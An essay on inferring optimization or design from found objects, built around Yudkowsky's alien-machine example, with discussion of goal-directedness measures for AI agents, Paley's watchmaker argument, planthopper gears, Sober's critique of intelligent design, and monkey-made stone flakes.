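Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) defines intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. The online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares this with defining an engine as anything that turns other energy into motion, whatever its parts. The new definition is looser than the old one because it includes systems that operate in narrow domains. The supplement counts the stock market's forecasts of share prices as prediction and the moves of the chess program Stockfish as steering.

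Two very good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, because their forecasts can be checked against the same reality, but two very good steerers may aim for opposite outcomes. Fully judging how well someone steers therefore requires knowing what they want. In the supplement's example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, so ending up with a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob.

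A footnote in the supplement, however, allows that some steering strategies may be good whatever the destination, just as a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will want to go. The gears and cables are evidence of this kind of skill. The pizza example concerns full evaluation, but the traveller only needs to establish that his object came from a competent process.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, objects that the definition merges understanding with acting. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent by definition, and the book assumes its conclusion about dangerous machines. The review gives the example of an economist, who can understand markets without directing them. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in the supplement that very good prediction sometimes requires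 planning, such as when a predictor has to design experiments. The review replies that this shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions.

This is a fair warning about definitions. Whether a particular predictor also acts on the world is a factual question that a definition can't answer. The difficulty doesn't arise with the alien machine, because something built it, so the traveller is reasoning about a process that certainly acted. The review is weaker on language models, the systems behind chatbots. It asserts that they only predict, and that the planning parts of AI agents are conventional software written by people. But in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid one step at a time and decoded plans several moves long from its internal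 activity.

### Measuring goal-directedness when the goal is unknown

Researchers who study AI agents now face a version of the traveller's problem, but they have the advantage of having their subjects present. If they know the task, they can compare an agent's performance with the best its abilities would allow, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) does. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance.

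MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues some goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse with cheese to its left or right scores about 0.28 bits if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 1 bit if it always does. When they don't know the goal, they take the highest score that any goal in a chosen class achieves. This raises Hanson's objection again, because any fixed pattern of behavior scores perfectly on the goal of behaving in exactly that way. They avoid this by considering only goals about things other than the behavior itself, such as where the mouse ends up, and they mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative.

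One of their theorems supports the traveller's method of judging parts. If a system's choices affect a distant target only through certain intermediate steps, the system scores at least as high for goals about those steps as for goals about the target. So if the aliens' designs served their final purpose only through the force and current the machine delivers, the aliens would look at least as goal-directed about delivering force and current as about that purpose, and an observer could assess this without tracing the machine's effects all the way to the purpose.

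He may still get the goal wrong. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that a simulated agent was trying to reach. The agent's score for its true goal fell, because a larger region is easier to reach, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal fitted its behavior better than the real one. The method also requires trying out different policies in the agent's environment, so it can't be used on a single found object.

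Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to decide between such nested goals. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Yudkowsky accepted part of this in 2008, when he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as it would the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning what the human wanted. The nested goals matter less to the traveller, who need not choose between them as long as most of them would require the same parts.

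A finding by Arghal and colleagues is more awkward for Yudkowsky, because his argument relies on instrumental value. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, their agent fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key in about two thirds of runs. An observer who assumed that the agent had a use for whatever it collected would have wrongly inferred that there was a locked door.

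## Objections: nature, evolution and the watchmaker

Some of the essay's first readers thought Yudkowsky was about to misread useful-looking objects by overlooking one of their possible causes. Caledonian warned him that he had come very close to restating the watchmaker argument, one of the best-known arguments for the existence of God.

### Paley's watch

The English clergyman William Paley gave the argument its famous form in *Natural Theology* (1802). Someone who finds a stone on a heath might suppose that it has always been there, but nobody would suppose this of a watch. Paley examines the watch's parts much as an engineer would. The teeth of the wheels mesh and carry the force of the spring to the hands. The wheels are brass because brass doesn't rust, and the spring is steel because steel is elastic. If the parts had other shapes or were arranged differently, the watch would not tell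 the time. Paley concludes that the watch had a maker and applies the same reasoning to eyes and other organs.

Yudkowsky's remarks about chrome and meshing gears closely resemble Paley's argument, except that the person who finds Paley's watch knows what a watch is for. He may be unable to explain a few of the parts, but he judges the rest by whether they help to show the hour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* notes that design and purpose are closely related, which is why philosophers also call these arguments teleological, from the Greek word for a goal. The traveller on the alien planet doesn't know the machine's overall purpose. He has only the expectation that its makers' goals are orderly, and that many orderly goals would call for durable wheels.

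Yudkowsky had heard Caledonian's complaint before. In *Optimization* he recalls that when he explains these ideas to general audiences, somebody usually asks whether this is the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms will never produce a working rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees that it won't, but in his view creationists go wrong by considering only design and pure accident. They leave out natural selection, which retains helpful chance mutations and so builds up complexity over billions of years. Paley came quite close to this explanation when he imagined a watch that produces other watches, but he thought it would only increase his admiration for whoever made the first one. The watches in his example don't vary in ways that would let better ones gradually replace worse ones.

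Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that the watchmaker argument went wrong only in concluding that the designer was God, and that aliens are a very different hypothesis in a universe that we already know can produce intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* likewise treats the identification of the designer with God as a separable second step. Yudkowsky never takes that step, and aliens do deserve a higher prior in his example. But Paley's first step, inferring a designer, was also a mistake, because rabbits had none. The inference from the alien machine survives Caledonian's objection because it requires only an optimization process, and natural selection, the cause that Paley missed, is one.

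### Gears that grew

The stronger conclusion, that an intelligence made the machine, is harder to defend. In 2013 Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton reported in *Science* that young planthoppers of the genus *Issus*, small jumping insects, have working gears. Each hind leg has a curved row of 10 to 12 teeth where it meets the body, and the two rows mesh when the insect jumps. If one leg pushed off before the other, the insect would spin sideways. The gears keep the legs within about 30 millionths of a second of each other, which is more precise than nerve signals alone would allow. Planthoppers lose the gears at their last moult, and the adults jump without them.

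Natural selection consistently favors organisms that leave more offspring, so its preference ordering is very stable. A jumping insect therefore faces one of the same subproblems as the alien engineer, carrying force from one moving part to another. If Yudkowsky is right about shared subproblems, evolution should sometimes produce gears. It has, so we can't infer an engineer from gears alone.

Suppose the traveller would find meshing gears on one in 1,000 planets with engineers, and on one in 10,000 planets with life but no engineers. The gears then favor engineers over natural selection by a factor of only 10, compared with about a billion over accident in the earlier calculation. If he believed beforehand that planets with life but no engineers were 100 times as common as planets with engineers, he should still think natural selection ten times as likely as engineers after seeing the gears.

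He would do better to look for features that engineers produce far more often than evolution does. When readers revisited the essay in 2012, one suggested asking whether the object is alive and reproduces, and whether its materials could form only at energies well above those available nearby. The reader noted that life can use metal but doesn't smelt it. Limpets, for example, harden their teeth with an iron mineral but don't grow refined iron. Both tests would classify *Issus* correctly, since its gears are part of an animal that reproduces and are made of the same material as the rest of its outer skeleton.

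Checking whether something reproduces is less useful for things that organisms build, because hives and beaver dams don't reproduce either. Another reader in 2012 imagined alien "bees" that make metal gears and assemble machines by instinct, and expected all their machines to be rather similar. Factory goods are similar too, so a hundred identical machines would do little to show whether instinct or intelligence produced them. A hundred machines that each suited a different site would be better evidence of intelligence, especially if some sites posed problems too recent for natural selection to have produced an instinct for solving them.

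The traveller has only one machine to examine. Its chrome and superconductor are stronger evidence of engineers than gears alone would be, but he knows only what organisms on Earth can grow or build. He can't rule out that the machine came from a hive, so the objection succeeds on this point.

### Bombs and toasters

The commenter who brought up bombs thought it impossible to call anything well designed without speculating about its function. The bomb is a weaker example than it looks, because until it goes off it has to survive storage and transport, its casing has to hold the charge, and its fuse has to work at the right time. A traveller who found an unexploded bomb would see durable parts with recognizable functions. If he arrived after the explosion, he would find scattered fragments and might well not realize that someone had made them.

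A toaster is a better example of the commenter's point. Its heating element needs wire that resists the current and gets hot, so the alien superconductor would be useless there, however well it carries electricity. The commenter is right that "good" always means good for some job. Yudkowsky asks whether the traveller can recognize the machine as being "in any sense well-designed". The traveller can say only that certain parts are very good at certain jobs, and the machine as a whole might still be a failed prototype.

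A traveller can guess at many jobs and still have strong evidence of optimization, although Hanson's problem might seem to return if he can keep guessing until he finds something the object does superbly. Suppose he tries 1,000 jobs, and for each one an unoptimized object has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of doing as well as the part in front of him. The chance that it does at least one of the jobs that well is at most 1,000/2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 billion. Trying 1,000 jobs therefore reduces his evidence from 40 bits to about 30.

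This argument works only if the traveller could have listed the jobs, such as carrying force, carrying current and keeping a shape, before he landed. If he adds jobs to suit the machine, its fit to the list is no longer evidence of optimization. Shared subproblems answer the objection because he can derive them from physics and engineering without looking at the machine.

### A salt crystal and a storm

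Some readers thought that the traveller could do without functions. A commenter named Scott argued by elimination that somebody must have designed the machine, since natural processes can't produce a gleaming object full of clockwork. Another reader replied that this is essentially Paley's argument. It also depends on the traveller's knowledge of natural processes, which may be poor on an alien planet. Someone else asked whether visitors in a UFO would mistake a beach for a machine, since grains of sand are durable and often nearly round. A beach would be impressive if nature seldom made such grains, but wind and water make them in enormous numbers.

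A better example for Scott's side is a single crystal of salt in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical pentagonal faces. The commenter who proposed it contrasted it with a pile of mud, which is natural even though an exact description of it would take an enormous amount of information. The crystal can be described in a few sentences, but the commenter called it "undeniable evidence of intelligent design" because salt naturally forms cubes. The crystal has no evident function, so the traveller would be recognizing a maker without relying on shared subproblems.

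In *Tales of the Dodecahedron*, the mathematician John Baez (2006) also wrote that the shape doesn't occur in nature. This is true of ordinary crystals such as salt, because a repeating lattice of atoms can't have the fivefold symmetry of a regular dodecahedron. But salt grown in water with enough glycine, a simple amino acid, can form a different twelve-sided solid with diamond-shaped faces. And the single-celled alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* covers itself with twelve pentagonal plates that form a dodecahedron. Anyone who argues from what nature doesn't make has to consider such cases, and "undeniable" is too strong.

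The traveller also needs assumptions about makers to infer design from the crystal. An irregular lump of salt, like a scratched rock, would persuade nobody that it was designed, however improbable its exact shape. The dodecahedron is more persuasive because people expect makers to choose simple shapes more often than any particular irregular one, as they would under a prior that favors goals with short descriptions. The inference from the crystal therefore depends on this kind of prior as much as the inference from the gears does, but the crystal shows that an object can fit such a prior without being useful.

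Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studies simple programs, doubts that any abstract property identifies intelligence. In *A New Kind of Science*, he concludes that the basic difficulty in finding extraterrestrial intelligence is finding systems similar enough to humans in their details for people to recognize what they do as intelligent. He points out that someone who sees a splash of paint can hardly tell whether it is art without knowing its cultural background.

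In the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Stephen Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that exchanges signals with swirling patterns on a distant planet. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behavior isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. He is therefore willing to call the weather an alien intelligence, though he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes to it.

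Wolfram's view conflicts with Yudkowsky's, whose traveller is supposed to be able to tell a machine from a rainstorm. But Yudkowsky could accept everything Wolfram believes about computation, because a system can compute a great deal without steering towards any outcome. The weather is an example, since a small disturbance can send it to a quite different outcome. Meshing gears, meanwhile, transmit force whether or not their makers resembled humans. Optimization therefore has an abstract mark, even if a storm computes as much as a brain.

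Wolfram has a stronger case about who can recognize that mark. According to the Wolfram Institute essay, electricity was once beyond human understanding. A traveller from 1700 would have taken the superconducting cable for a piece of cord, and a present-day traveller might walk past devices that solve problems no physicist has thought of. One of Yudkowsky's commenters similarly thought that the inference depends on how close the observer and the makers are in development. The traveller will therefore overlook some makers, but those he recognizes need only share some of his engineering problems.

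### What a designer would want

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, criticizes the claim that an intelligent designer crafted complex features of organisms, such as the vertebrate eye. He argues that the probability of seeing such features if a designer exists depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that no truly intelligent designer would have given pandas their clumsy "thumb", a spur of bone used for stripping bamboo. Creationists replied that Gould couldn't know what the designer was trying to achieve. Sober thinks this reply is good but damages the creationists' own case, because if nobody knows the designer's aims, the design hypothesis predicts almost nothing about eyes except that they exist.

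Sober requires independent evidence for any assumption about a designer's goals and abilities, because otherwise anyone could fill the gap by assuming that the designer wanted exactly these eyes. When scientists test the laws of optics by observing an eclipse, they need to know the positions of the sun, the moon and the Earth, which they can justify without assuming the laws of optics or using the eclipse data. Under the same rule, the traveller couldn't infer from the gears that the aliens wanted gears and then use that to explain the gears.

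The orderly prior meets part of this requirement. The traveller held it before he saw the machine, and he has evidence for it from elsewhere. The preferences of people, other animals and natural selection all last long enough to make durable equipment or organs worthwhile. These examples all come from one planet, which weakens the evidence, but the inference doesn't require him to be confident.

He can't derive from the prior what the aliens are able to do, or what share of orderly goals lead to gears. He knows that at least one species, his own, can make gears. He has no precedent for the flexible superconductor, and can only guess how many civilizations would ever learn to make one. Sober's objection is right to the extent that a figure such as one goal in 1,000 needs support from engineering, and that support will be rough.

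Assuming too capable a designer would also ruin the inference. Durable metal is useful to makers whose equipment would otherwise wear out, and gears are useful to makers who can't effortlessly produce force wherever they like. An all-powerful designer would have neither problem. Paley saw this difficulty, calling contrivance "the refuge of imperfection" and asking why God would give animals an organ as elaborate as the eye instead of simply giving them sight. He answered that contrivances let rational creatures see evidence of God's wisdom. This assumes something about the designer's aims without independent support, whereas Yudkowsky assumes only that aliens have to work within the same physics as everyone else.

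*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) rejects the requirement of independent evidence as too strict, because it would rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. On this view, the biological design argument is testable but fails because it conflicts with the evidence and does little to unify the facts. The traveller would then have an easier task. Archaeologists seem to be in a similar position when they recognize an object as an artifact before knowing what it was for.

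### Flakes that nobody meant to make

Archaeologists can make this inference wrongly, as monkeys have shown. Sharp stone flakes are among the oldest surviving evidence of human toolmaking. Cutting is a subproblem of many goals, so a sharp-edged flake looks like a deliberate solution, especially if it has the shell-like fracture surface that a well-placed blow leaves.

In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* on wild capuchin monkeys in Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil. The monkeys pound stones against each other and sometimes lick the crushed surface, perhaps for minerals. The researchers examined 111 broken stones, some collected just after the monkeys dropped them and others found on the surface or in an excavation. About half of the flakes had the shell-like fracture that archaeologists associate with early humans and their relatives, but the researchers never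 saw a monkey use a flake to cut anything.

Proffitt led another study, published in *Science Advances* in 2023, of long-tailed macaques in Thailand that crack oil-palm nuts between stones. When a blow misses the nut, it can knock a piece off the stone. The researchers collected more than 1,000 pieces of stone at 40 nut-cracking sites, and many resembled flakes from some of the earliest human sites. They concluded that archaeologists who hadn't watched the monkeys would probably have thought the pieces were made deliberately by toolmakers.

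The macaques are trying to get the nuts, and the flakes are waste. An observer who inferred from a sharp edge that somebody had wanted one would be wrong, even though an optimization process did produce the flake and the flake would be good for cutting. He would have underestimated the probability of getting such flakes without a toolmaker. Archaeologists understood how stone fractures but still had to discover that monkeys break it in this way.

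Suppose an archaeologist expects sharp flakes at half of all toolmaking sites and at one in 10,000 other sites. Finding flakes at a site then favors toolmakers by a factor of 5,000. If monkeys turn out to leave such flakes at half the other sites in the region, the factor falls to 1. Finding a thousand flakes at one site would not restore it, because monkeys could have left them all.

The alien machine is better evidence of optimization than a stone flake because its parts work together. One lucky blow can make a sharp edge, but the machine's dozens of gears have to fit one another, and the parts of a by-product seldom fit together that way. A traveller who found only a length of superconducting cable would have to consider whether it was a by-product of something else.
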